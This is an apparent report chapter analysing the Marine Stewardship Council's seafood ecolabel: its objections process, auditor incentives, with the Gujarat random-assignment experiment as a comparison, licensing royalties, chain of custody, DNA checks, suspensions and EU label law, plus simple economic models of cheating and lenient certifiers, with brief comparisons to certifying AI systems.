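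In 2009, while the certifier was still assessing the Pacific hake fishery, scientists published a new stock assessment that indicated a greater risk than earlier work had. The certifier did not take it into account, and Oceana and the Monterey Bay Aquarium objected, arguing that it should have. The adjudicator ruled that the MSC's procedures allowed the omission, and added that the new assessment predicted the stock would decline to its lower limit but not below it. In another case, objectors cited court rulings that the Gulf of Alaska pollock fishery had not complied with national law. The MSC later explained that its requirement of "respect for laws" did not mean perfect compliance.

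The fee for objecting also limited who could object. The maximum was £15,000 until August 2010, when the MSC cut it to £5,000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Danish conservationists withdrew an objection to one mussel fishery because of the cost, and a local man's objection to another ended with the fee unpaid.

Christian and colleagues conclude that the standard is too vague and that certifiers and adjudicators interpret it too generously. Several of these researchers worked for organisations that had objected unsuccessfully, including Greenpeace, Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, and the paper describes the cases largely from the objectors' side. Its count of failed appeals may still be accurate, but it cannot show how many of the certifiers' decisions were mistaken.

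In a formal response to the journal, the MSC argued that objections are not contests with a winner and a loser, and that they had led to changes, WholeFoods Magazine reported. The MSC's later figures, in *The MSC objections procedure*, cover 46 assessments since 2001. Four-fifths of them changed after an objection. In just over a tenth, the adjudicator dismissed the objection after a hearing and nothing changed. Two fisheries failed to get certificates.

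The two accounts are compatible. Objections stopped about one certificate in 20 by either count, but they often changed scores, conditions or action plans. For example, objectors to a Chilean hake fishery feared that its gear could trap albatrosses. The fishery agreed to collect better data and take measures to reduce the danger, and it received a certificate with conditions in 2019. The MSC's figure of four-fifths includes any assessment that changed, however small the change.

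The MSC has revised the procedure several times. After a review that began in late 2015, it changed when outsiders could comment and how it handled disputes, as Saving Seafood reported. When someone challenged the certification of an Australian orange roughy fishery in July 2024, adjudicators still decided whether an objection had a reasonable chance of success, according to the MSC's *At least one notice of objection has been received* (2024).

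A pilot that began in February 2025 gave ASI most of the work of handling objections. The Marine Stewardship Council's *The MSC objections process* explains that an adjudicator now first decides whether the objector is eligible. ASI then investigates whether the certifier followed the assessment process and publishes any breaches it finds. The certifier must respond, and correct its report where necessary, before making a final decision. ASI can still refer a case to an adjudicator, who holds a hearing if talks fail. Objectors pay a fee but can request a waiver in exceptional circumstances.

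ASI knows more about auditing than most lawyers do, and its investigation may save objectors the expense of a hearing. But ASI accredited the certifiers it now investigates, so a serious failure by one of them may reflect badly on its own supervision. Objectors must still rely on information that the certifier received during the assessment, unless the certifier's errors kept them from taking part properly.

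### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Finding out how often auditors are wrong requires comparing their reports with independent measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this for factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

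The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose their own. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.

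Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They took these "back-checks" at the same places in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit.

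Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges back-check some plants under the old system too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. For most plants, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which would pass without looking suspiciously good.

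| Share of smoke readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Changing the incentives therefore improved reporting without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

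The factories also polluted less under the new system. The researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, and average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the experimenters' own research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect, although those plants had poor records and Duflo and colleagues believe the readings were genuine.

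The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The state regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when their audits were accurate.

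The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The parts probably work best together. Without back-checks, auditors can accept higher pay and still invent numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient will still win business. And a randomly assigned auditor will skip samples if the fee does not cover them.

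Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They caution that their results cover two years, and that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. They suggest that random assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

Gujarat adopted a version of the system in 2015. Plants there still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, and software now assigns the auditors at random. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since put random assignment into national rules for environmental audits. The rules bar auditors with financial ties to a project, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that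 the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment.

### How the MSC scheme compares

| Gujarat experiment | MSC scheme |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | The fishery chooses its certifier |
| A central pool paid a fixed fee | The fishery pays a price agreed in a confidential contract |
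| Independent teams repeated 20% of readings | Peer reviewers and ASI check the certifier's work, but no step repeats the assessment |
| More accurate auditors earned more | ASI can sanction a certifier, but accuracy earns no bonus |

However, the MSC's certifiers work much more openly than Gujarat's auditors did. The Gujarat regulator barely read the reports it received because it assumed they were unreliable. The MSC's certifiers publish their scores and reasoning, and rival fleets, scientists and campaigners can challenge them. A certifier that invented the size of a fish stock would contradict the government assessment it was supposed to use.

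A certifier that used real evidence but judged it leniently would be harder to catch. Small differences in judgement can decide the result. For the haddock fishery described earlier, ten marks on one indicator separated a pass from a failure. The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could take the same measurement soon afterwards. Another laboratory could also rerun a safety test on the same AI model. But repeating a measurement or a test would not settle whether the managers of a fishery or an AI company make good decisions.

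The closest equivalent for fisheries would be a second team that scored the same evidence without seeing the first team's results. Repeating a random fifth of the 86 assessments under way at the end of March 2026 would add about 17 assessments. At the full price of £50,000 to £120,000 each, they would cost roughly £0.9 million to £2 million, or 2% to 6% of the MSC's income for the year, though the actual cost would probably be lower because the second team could reuse the documents. Two careful teams would sometimes disagree, so one high score would be weak evidence of leniency, but a certifier that repeatedly scored above its checkers would be more likely to be lenient.

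Changing who chooses the certifier would be harder. Gujarat could impose its system because the law required factories to have audits, but fisheries join the MSC voluntarily, and some might leave if they could no longer compare prices. They would also want assessors who understood their gear and species, so the MSC could draw at random from certifiers with that expertise and keep the assignment for the five years of a certificate. The fishery could continue to pay, at a fixed price, as factories in Gujarat now do.

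## How the label is licensed, paid for and traced to the fish

### A contract to use a trademark

The blue label is a registered trademark. A company may display it only after signing a label licence with Marine Stewardship Council International (MSCI), the MSC's trading subsidiary, and the MSC treats any unauthorised display as trademark infringement.

The licensee is normally the company that owns the seafood when it goes into labelled packaging, according to the MSC's *Ecolabel User Guide* (2024). If a processor packs haddock under a supermarket's own brand, the processor is the licensee. A subcontractor that packs the fish on the processor's behalf does not need a licence. A supermarket that puts the label on its fish counter needs its own licence, as does a restaurant that prints the label on a menu.

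A company that wants to label its own products must first have a chain of custody certificate. A licence then lets it use the label on packaging, menus, websites and advertising. It must send its designs to the licensing team and wait for written approval before printing, as the MSC explains. Most of the design rules cover things like colour and size, but one forbids any display implying that uncertified seafood is certified.

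At least 95% of the seafood in a labelled product, by weight, must be certified. A 200-gram seafood mix could therefore contain 10 grams of uncertified prawns. With 15 grams it could not carry the label, but the packer could name the certified species in a statement on the back and would still pay full royalties for doing so.

The MSC's *Empowering Consumers Directive*, a guide to new European rules, states that companies can no longer use the label if a certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate behind it. A packer with perfect records can therefore lose the label on its haddock because the fishery's certificate was suspended. If the packer switches to another certified fishery, the suspended one loses a customer. An AI developer that sold its own models would usually be both the certified party and the licensee, so it could not replace a failed certificate by changing supplier.

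### The bill for £15 million of labelled sales

Licensees pay an annual fee and, if they label products for consumers, a royalty. The annual fee evidently now has the five tiers listed in the 2024 guide and on the MSC's working application page. The lowest is £200, for sales of up to £250,000, and the highest is £4,000, for sales above £5 million. An MSC page with a defunct application form still lists three tiers, of £160, £800 and £1,600. The royalty rates are the same in both versions.

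For a company that sells £15 million of labelled fish in a year, the royalty works out as follows.

| Labelled sales in the year | Rate | Royalty due |
|---|---|---|
| First £10 million | 0.50% | £50,000 |
| £10 million to £20 million | 0.45% | £22,500 |
| £20 million to £30 million | 0.40% | None |
| £30 million to £40 million | 0.35% | None |
| Above £40 million | 0.30% | None |

The royalty is £72,500, and the annual fee brings the total to £76,500, or 0.51% of sales. Each royalty rate applies only to the sales within its band. In the guide's example, a company with £25 million of sales pays 0.50% on the first £10 million, 0.45% on the next £10 million and 0.40% on the rest. This calculation assumes that the company also sold more than £5 million the year before, because an existing licensee's annual fee depends on the previous year's sales.

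Large licensees pay a smaller percentage of their labelled sales in royalties. A company with £100 million of labelled sales would owe £350,000, or 0.35%. The MSC charges the royalty only once in each supply chain, on the wholesale value of the whole product. The royalty on a fish pie is therefore charged on the potatoes as well as the fish, but if the processor has already paid it, the supermarket does not pay again. On a pack with a wholesale price of £3, the royalty is at most 1.5 pence.

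Restaurants pay a separate tariff based mainly on the number of sites. A chain with ten restaurants that buys £600,000 of certified seafood a year pays an annual fee of £800 plus £140 for each site after the first, or £2,060 in all. Chains with more than 225 sites pay the standard royalty. Schools, charities, the media and accredited certifiers can apply to use the label for free. A fishmonger buying no more than £250,000 of certified fish pays £200 and no royalty.

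Licensees pay every year and the royalty grows with their sales, which is why licensing can support an organisation the size of the MSC.

### What the royalties pay for

In the year to March 2025, the MSC received £33.73 million. Royalties brought in £28.25 million of that and annual fees £3.03 million. Donations came to only £0.25 million, down from £0.91 million the year before. The MSC spent £34.82 million, more than half of it on staff.

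The MSC's next annual report, *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood* (2026), shows that licensing brought in about £34.4 million, nearly 9% more than licensing and related activities had a year earlier. Over the same period, the certified share of the world's wild catch fell from 18.9% to 18.4%. Royalties depend on how much of the certified catch companies choose to label and on its price, so they evidently do not rise and fall with the size of that catch.

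Even so, companies can label only certified fish. In the 2024/25 accounts, the trustees call certified fish "the fuel that facilitates the generation of ecolabel royalty income". They list the MSC's dependence on "a single charging point" for 90% of revenue as a major risk. The next risk listed is a "significant adverse reaction" by many fisheries to version 3 of the standard. The trustees were addressing this risk through the temporary exemption and the review described earlier.

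Because the MSC depends on royalties, it can be argued that it benefits from a larger certified supply, and so from a lower pass mark. This incentive could matter even if nobody influences an individual audit, because the trustees could postpone a difficult requirement or choose the weaker of two drafts. The MSC's aim of having more than a third of the world's catch in its programme by 2030 adds to this incentive.

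The MSC replies that it stays impartial because certifiers keep all the assessment fees. This removes one temptation, since the MSC earns nothing merely because a fishery passes. But the criticism is about the standard that all fisheries have to meet, rather than decisions about particular ones.

The label's reputation is a better defence, because the royalties also depend on it. Brand owners use the label voluntarily and could stop paying for it if they no longer believed shoppers trusted it. The MSC can also withstand the loss of one fishery more easily because its income comes from many. It keeps reserves partly for this purpose, and in March 2025 its free reserves of £35.35 million would have covered about a year of budgeted spending. These safeguards work best against a scandal that shoppers hear about, but shoppers might never hear about a gradual loosening of the requirements for seabirds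 or seabeds.

The MSC sets aside 5% of its volume royalties, roughly £1.4 million in 2024/25, for its Ocean Stewardship Fund, which makes grants for research and improvements in fisheries. The fund also helps some certified fisheries with the cost of recertification, so the MSC, which takes no money from certifiers, helps some of their clients pay them.

The trustees hope to make the MSC less reliant on royalties by offering new services, including the Improvement Program for fisheries that are not yet ready for assessment. A second source of income would make it easier for the MSC to withstand a fall in labelled sales. But if that income came from fisheries hoping to be certified, the MSC would have a direct financial relationship with the parties being assessed against its standard.

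### From the boat to the box

The chain of custody covers the fish from the point where the fishery's certificate ends. Suppose a wholesaler buys haddock landed by a certified trawler and sells it to a processor, who packs fillets for a supermarket. The wholesaler and the processor each need a chain of custody certificate from an independent certifier.

A company must be able to prove that the fish it receives was certified at the point of purchase. While the fish is on the premises, staff must keep it identifiable and separate from uncertified fish. In a factory this can mean marked crates, separate storage and separate production runs. When the company sells the fish, its records must show that the fish is still eligible to be sold as certified.

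The processor then puts the label on the pack, with a short approved statement about what it means and a chain of custody code, as the MSC requires. The code normally belongs to the company that owned the fish when it went into the labelled packaging. The code does not identify the boat or the fishery, so an investigator who doubted the fillets' origin would have to start with the processor's purchase records and work backwards through the wholesaler.

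Chain of custody certification can end at a sealed pack. A shop that sells tamper-proof packs without opening or relabelling them does not need a certificate, but a supermarket that unpacks loose fillets and labels them on its counter does, because it could mix them with uncertified fish.

Auditors also need to compare quantities, because a company can keep fish in separate crates and still be dishonest. If 100 tonnes of whole haddock yields 45 tonnes of fillets, a processor that bought 100 tonnes of certified haddock and sold 70 tonnes of labelled fillets must have got the other 25 tonnes elsewhere. The comparison is less reliable if the processor can exaggerate its yield, or if a supplier has already sold it uncertified fish with false papers.

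In March 2025, 5,962 companies and groups held chain of custody certificates. China had the most, followed by the United States and Japan. Growth had slowed from about 13% a year between 2016 and 2018 to 2.5% between 2022 and 2024. The MSC has since been reviewing the supply-chain standard to make it less complex. Every company that drops out breaks the chain of custody for the fish it handles, so the MSC can lose labelled sales if a requirement is too burdensome, even when the fishery and the packer both want the label.

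### Testing the fish itself

Genetic tests offer a check that does not depend on the paperwork. A laboratory reads part of the DNA in a fillet and compares it with samples of known origin. This can usually identify the species, but telling apart two populations of one species is harder because they may share most of their genetic variants.

Marko, Nance and Guynn (2011), in *Genetic Detection of Mislabeled Fish from a Certified Sustainable Fishery*, used genetic tests to check the species and origin of Chilean sea bass sold with the MSC label in American shops. The fish should have been Patagonian toothfish from around South Georgia in the South Atlantic. Three of the 36 fish were other species, and five of the remaining 33 had genetic variants that scientists had not found in the South Georgia population.

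In total, eight of the 36 fish, or 22%, appeared not to come from the certified fishery. The sample was small and covered only one species, which is expensive and therefore an attractive target for fraud. The evidence on origin is also weaker than that on species, because a rare variant can exist in the South Georgia population without appearing in the reference samples.

A much larger study by Barendse and colleagues (2019), *DNA Barcoding Validates Species Labelling of Certified Seafood*, tested 1,402 MSC-labelled products from 18 countries. Only 13, or 0.9%, contained the wrong species. Estimates for seafood in general are often far higher, although many come from studies of species already suspected of being mislabelled. The lead author worked for the MSC, but the number of products and countries makes the result hard to dismiss.

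Barendse and colleagues' result is strong evidence that labelled cod is cod, but it does not establish that the cod came from a certified fishery, because uncertified boats may catch the same species nearby. That substitution is easier to hide than a swap of species, because a buyer would not notice it and a routine species test would not detect it. Marko and colleagues' method comes closer to testing the label's claim about origin, but it works only if populations differ genetically and there are good reference samples. For many fisheries the records are still the main evidence of origin.

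### Who receives the higher price

Labelled fish often costs more in shops. In *The Elusive Price Premium for Ecolabelled Products* (2011), Roheim, Asche and Insignares analysed supermarket sales of frozen Alaska pollock in London. They compared products with similar characteristics, such as brand and package size, and estimated that the MSC label added about 14% to the price.

The price premium for ecolabelled fish varies by species. Asche and Bronnmann (2017), in *Price Premiums for Ecolabelled Seafood*, estimated it at about 30% for cod in Germany and 4% for Alaska pollock, and found no statistically significant premium for saithe. These estimates compare products on sale, and statistical adjustment cannot remove every difference between them. For example, a brand that pays for certified fish may also use better fillets or spend more on advertising.

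Even a 4% premium in shops is eight times the highest royalty rate, but a retailer may charge more for labelled fillets while paying its supplier the usual price. In *Price Premiums for Providing Eco-labelled Seafood*, Blomquist, Bartolino and Waldo (2015) studied Swedish fishers landing cod from the Baltic and found no evidence that certified cod sold for more at the dock.

One Swedish fishery is too little evidence to draw conclusions about others, and a fishery can gain from certification without a higher price if it keeps a customer who would otherwise buy elsewhere. Still, fishers have to change how they fish, and the studies provide better evidence of a price premium for businesses that sell the fish to consumers than for the fishers.

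### When the label is taken away

Certifiers suspended the certificates for north-east Atlantic mackerel in March 2019. The stock was declining, and the countries that fish it had not agreed on how to share the catch. Each country set its own quota, and together the quotas exceeded the catch that scientists advised. At the end of 2020, certifiers also suspended the certificates for Atlanto-Scandian herring and blue whiting in the same region, for similar reasons.

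A fleet that stayed within its national quota still lost the label because the stock as a whole was being overfished, which the boats could not solve on their own. The suspension gave fishing companies and their customers a reason to press governments for an agreement, but governments had other interests. In a later German press release, *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck*, the MSC was still calling on the coastal states to agree on sustainable quotas.

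Many shops kept selling mackerel without the label. In its 2024/25 accounts, the MSC says the loss of labelled mackerel and herring products slowed growth. But the number of labelled products on sale rose by almost 1,000 that year to more than 21,800, mainly because of tuna, and royalties rose by 3.3%. The MSC could evidently afford to let certifiers enforce the rule. Its trustees still regard such disputes between governments as a major risk to the programme and keep a "heatmap" of fisheries that may face suspension.

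The market reacted more sharply when the Gulf of Maine lobster fishery's certificate was suspended in December 2022. A federal court had ruled that the US government's regulation of the fishery broke laws protecting endangered North Atlantic right whales, which can get entangled in lobster gear. The certifier concluded that the fishery no longer met the MSC's requirement to comply with the law. Whole Foods Market, an American supermarket chain, said it would stop buying Gulf of Maine lobster.

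Seafood Watch, a rating programme run by the Monterey Bay Aquarium, had also told consumers to avoid the lobster a few months earlier. Whole Foods cited both decisions, so the effect of losing the MSC label can't be separated from the effect of the poor rating. The episode does show that a suspended fishery can lose an important customer if that customer requires certification or a good rating. Mackerel fleets also lost the label but kept many of their buyers.

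### A European law on sustainability labels

Until recently, a company in the European Union could put a green label of its own design on its packaging, subject only to general rules against misleading consumers. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, reports in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* that almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels have very weak verification or none.

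The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) changed this from 27 September 2026. Companies may now show consumers a sustainability label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its terms and meet four criteria:

- It is open on fair terms to every trader willing and able to comply.
- Its owner develops the requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders.
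- It has procedures for dealing with breaches, including suspending or withdrawing the label.
- A competent third party, independent of both the owner and the trader, monitors compliance through an objective procedure.

The last criterion makes part of the MSC's structure a legal requirement. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that the scheme owner and the monitoring body must be separate legal entities, even if some international standards would allow a single entity to do both. The owner may be a company that uses the label itself, as long as its competitors can join on equal terms. These are the Commission's preliminary views, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

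The MSC already had open membership, public consultations, suspensions and accredited certifiers, so it did not have to reorganise, but it had to reword the statement printed with its label. The statement used to describe a "certified sustainable fishery" and now refers to the MSC's "environmental standard for fishing". According to the directive's preamble, a product should not be called sustainable on environmental grounds alone, because the word also covers social matters such as working conditions. The MSC acknowledges that its programme has no social requirements.

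Yet the label on the front of the pack still reads "Certified sustainable seafood". The MSC argues that this wording can stay because the directive does not count text inside a properly certified label as a generic claim. The Commission reads the definition the same way, but warns that labels are not a "safe haven" and that other rules on misleading consumers still apply. *New rules prompt eco-labels to update their claims, but the greenwash continues* (2026), by the conservation group Living Oceans, calls the changes slight and says the labels may still hide human rights and environmental harms.

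The directive deals more with who checks a label than with what they check. Each scheme still writes its own requirements, so an undemanding standard can qualify if an independent body enforces it. Companies can also still choose and pay their auditors, because the directive mentions ISO 17065, which the MSC's certifiers already follow, as one way to demonstrate independence.

The rules had no transition period for products already on sale, but national authorities have to enforce them, and the EEB complained in September that too many countries were late in adopting them. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) reports that a companion law on environmental claims has been stalled since 2025 over concerns about its effect on small businesses.

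Few AI safety labels would clearly fall under the directive. It covers labels that promote a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics, and its examples of social characteristics include human rights and equal treatment. A consumer label for AI systems tested for discrimination might therefore qualify, but a label for protecting a model's files from theft probably would not. The directive does not apply to sales between businesses.

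## When a licence makes real compliance pay

A fish processor with a label licence can earn the higher price of labelled fish by buying certified fish and keeping it separate from other fish, or by buying cheaper, uncertified fish and falsifying its purchase records. Simple algebra shows when honesty is more profitable, and when the label's owner gains by expelling a cheat.

### The company's choice

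Let *B* be the label benefit, the extra profit the licence brings each year after fees, and *c* the yearly cost of real compliance. Suppose outsiders or auditors expose a company that cheats with probability *d* in any year. Exposure ends the licence for good and costs the company a further *L*, for example in fines and lost customers. Money received next year is worth δ times as much as money this year, where δ is less than 1.

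An honest company earns *B* − *c* every year. If each year's earnings count δ times as much as the previous year's, the total is (*B* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

A cheat saves the cost of compliance, so each year it holds the licence it earns *B* minus an expected loss of *dL* from exposure. It keeps its licence from one year to the next with probability 1 − *d*, so each later year counts for δ(1 − *d*) times the one before. Its expected earnings total (*B* − *dL*)/(1 − δ + δ*d*).

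Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if the first total is no smaller than the second. Solving for *c* gives:

*c* ≤ *d*[δ*B* + (1 − δ)*L*] / (1 − δ + δ*d*)

The cost must also be no more than *B*. Otherwise an honest company does better without the label.

Suppose the label is worth £100,000 a year to the processor, compliance costs £40,000 a year, δ is 0.9 and exposure brings no further loss. Complying is worth £600,000 in total. Cheating is worth about £526,000 if the yearly chance of exposure is 10%, so the processor complies, but about £847,000 if the chance is 2%, so it cheats.

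The next table gives the highest compliance cost, as a share of the label benefit, at which honesty still pays when δ is 0.9.

| Yearly chance of exposure | No further loss | Further loss worth five years' label benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 24% |
| 10% | 47% | 74% |
| 50% | 82% | 100%, because a higher cost would make joining pointless |

Additional checking helps most where there is little of it. Raising the chance of exposure from 2% to 10% triples the affordable cost, but raising it from 10% to 50% less than doubles it. The affordable cost is also lower for less patient companies. If δ is 0.5 instead of 0.9, as it might be for a company that could go bankrupt within the year, the affordable cost at a 10% chance of exposure drops from 47% of the label benefit to 9%.

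If a company caught cheating loses only the benefit of the label, the most it can spend on real compliance and still come out ahead rises in proportion to that benefit. Barriers that keep new companies out of a market can therefore discourage fraud, because each company inside earns more from the label and has more to lose. Licence fees reduce the benefit, though the MSC's are small.

The calculation also assumes that a cheat who is exposed loses the licence permanently, but real schemes often do not enforce permanent bans. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) barred the company An Viet Phat Energy for three and a half years but let it return after 14 months, according to Earthsight, a group that investigates environmental crime. If a cheat with a 10% chance of exposure loses the licence for only one year, the most that compliance can cost and still pay off falls from 47% of the label benefit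 to about 8%.

Honest companies can lose their licences too, as the mackerel fleets did when governments failed to agree on quotas. If 2% of honest companies lose theirs each year, the affordable cost at a 10% chance of exposure falls from 47% to 38%, because honesty no longer fully protects the licence.

These figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out a lot. Companies can cheat on one requirement while meeting the rest, and they can spend money to hide their cheating. Some compliance pays for itself, for example when better records reduce waste. Buyers will also pay less for the label once they learn that many of its holders cheat, which reduces its benefit to companies.

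Arguedas and Blanco (2025) model a market where certified green sellers compete with ordinary sellers, uncertified green sellers and fraudulent ones. In their model, certification guarantees that a claim is true, so all the fraud happens outside the label. The condition above, by contrast, concerns fraud by companies that already have a licence.

### The standard owner's choice

Suppose a standard owner has *n* licensees that pay equal royalties, and it learns that one is cheating. Expelling the cheat costs the owner 1/*n* of its royalties. If it tolerates the cheat, outsiders find out with probability *e* in any year, and the owner then loses a share *s* of all its royalties because buyers stop trusting the label. Its expected loss from tolerance is a share *e* × *s* of its royalties, so enforcement pays when *n* ≥ 1/(*e* × *s*).

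If the chance of exposure is 10% and a scandal would cost 20% of royalties, tolerating a violator costs the label's owner an average of 2% of its royalty income. If licensees are equal-sized, enforcement pays when there are at least 50 of them. If their sizes differ, the owner gains by expelling a violator that pays less than 2% of its royalties, such as one that pays 1%, and loses by expelling one that pays 5%. A label for a handful of frontier developers would have far fewer than 50 licensees, so enforcement wouldn't pay unless exposure was likely and very costly.

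This model assumes that the two losses last equally long, and it covers only one cheat at a time. It leaves out the cost of an investigation, the warning that an expulsion gives other licensees, and the damage that the expulsion may do to the label. It also assumes that the owner cares only about money, which is a harsh view of a non-profit.

The more serious gap is that the model assumes the owner already knows about the cheating. An owner that would have to expel a large licensee may prefer not to investigate. The MSC leaves suspensions to certifiers, who receive no royalties but earn fees from the fisheries they would suspend.

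### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Competition among certifiers doesn't have to ruin a scheme if buyers know which certifier gave its approval. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the owner of an idea or product chooses a certifier to persuade potential users of its worth. The working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describes certifiers that differ in how much they favour the owner's interests over quality for users. A friendly certifier demands less, but its approval is less convincing. An owner with an excellent product can therefore use a friendly certifier, while an owner with a doubtful product needs approval from a tough certifier.

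Organisations that endorse technical standards seem to fit this pattern. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that those friendlier to a technology's sponsors asked for fewer concessions and tended to handle better standards. Choosing a friendly certifier is therefore not always a sign of poor quality. But in the model in *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005), an endorsement is effective only if the certifier gives enough weight to users' interests.

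Ecolabels remove much of this discipline because every certifier awards the same label. Shoppers cannot discount a lenient certifier's approval if they do not know which certifier gave it. A company with a doubtful product can then hire the most lenient certifier and carry the same label as everyone else.

Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, measured how far this happens under the FSC's timber label. Isman collected audit reports on forests certified between 2015 and 2019 and surveyed forest managers about their fees. The data included more than 6,000 yearly observations from the Americas and large parts of Asia. After adjusting for differences between the forests that each certifier audited, Isman found that the least rigorous certifier reported only about a third as many violations as the most rigorous one would have in the same circumstances.

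Forest companies evidently valued this leniency. On average, they would pay over $4,000 more for a certifier that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. That is about 40% of the average certification fee and half of the estimated net benefit of being certified. Changing certifiers cost a similar amount, which kept many companies from switching.

When the accreditation body, Assurance Services International, inspected a certifier, the certifier reported roughly twice as many violations. The same body oversees the MSC's certifiers, so more frequent inspections might make fishery audits stricter too. The result also suggests that audits miss or excuse many violations when no inspector is present.

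Making certifiers stricter can lower the total quality of forests if too many companies leave the scheme. Isman simulated what would happen if the accreditation body suspended the most lenient certifier. Participation fell by almost 6%, but total quality across forests inside and outside the scheme rose by 2.5%. Raising the minimum rigour improved total quality up to an increase of about 250%, beyond which the loss from companies leaving outweighed the gain among those that stayed. Isman measured quality by the expected number of reported violations, which companies must correct to stay certified, and not by the condition of the trees.

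A real change in the FSC's rules had a similar effect on participation. In 2014 it began requiring certified companies to preserve at least 80% of the intact forest on their land. Isman and co-authors found that Russian logging concessions with intact forest then became less likely to join or stay in the scheme than those without any. For some concessions with intact forest, complying probably now cost more than the label was worth. The study found signs that certified concessions preserved more intact forest, but no reduction in the loss of tree cover within it.

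Isman also modelled accreditation bodies. They help only if buyers understand enough to value accreditation or if the law requires it, and they should not be profit-maximising companies. An accreditation body that earned more by approving more certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as the certifiers it checks.

Campaigners say the FSC's oversight is too weak in practice. One group, Earthsight, accuses it of failing to act against certifiers that approve plainly non-compliant companies. Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (October 2025) reported Earthsight's estimate that fraud involving the label was worth billions of dollars a year. This estimate is weaker evidence than Isman's data because it comes from a campaign group, but it concerns the supply chain, which Isman did not study.

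Certifiers often keep the names of failed applicants secret. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) attribute this partly to sellers' wish to avoid the stigma of rejection. The MSC's confidential first stage lets applicants avoid that stigma. But secrecy also lets a rejected company try a more lenient certifier without buyers learning of the rejection.

### Labels that buyers cannot tell apart

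Even a label with rigorous auditors loses value if buyers do not know how demanding its standard is. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) analyses buyers who have to judge a product and its label's standard at the same time. If a company with a bad reputation displays the label, buyers may conclude that the standard is easy rather than that the company is good. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about refusing to join a club that would accept him.

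The effect is most harmful where a label could be most useful. Certification adds little for a company that people already rightly trust. It should do much more for a distrusted company that has really improved, but that company's reputation makes its label less convincing.

The paper also measures how much information a label loses when buyers do not know its pass mark. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and any pass mark in that range is equally likely. If buyers know the pass mark, the label halves the average squared error in their estimates of quality, from 1/12 to 1/24. If they do not, the error falls only to 1/18, so the label gives a third less information.

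Having several labels makes this worse. Suppose an easy label has a pass mark of 0.3 and a hard one has a pass mark of 0.8, and companies carry the hardest label they can get. Buyers who know the difference expect an average quality of 0.9 behind the hard label and 0.55 behind the easy one. Buyers who cannot tell the labels apart know only that a labelled product scored at least 0.3, so they expect 0.65 from both. A company that met the hard standard then has a higher cost but the same label benefit as one that met the easy standard.

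When disreputable companies adopt a label, buyers think less of the standard, which gives reputable companies a reason to avoid it. A new scheme therefore has a reason to recruit reputable companies first.

Harbaugh and colleagues assume that quality is fixed, so their model cannot show whether a label leads companies to improve. They also think the model fits consumer markets better than sales between businesses, where buyers have stronger reasons to find out what a label means. A supermarket chain or a bank, for example, can pay someone to read the standard.

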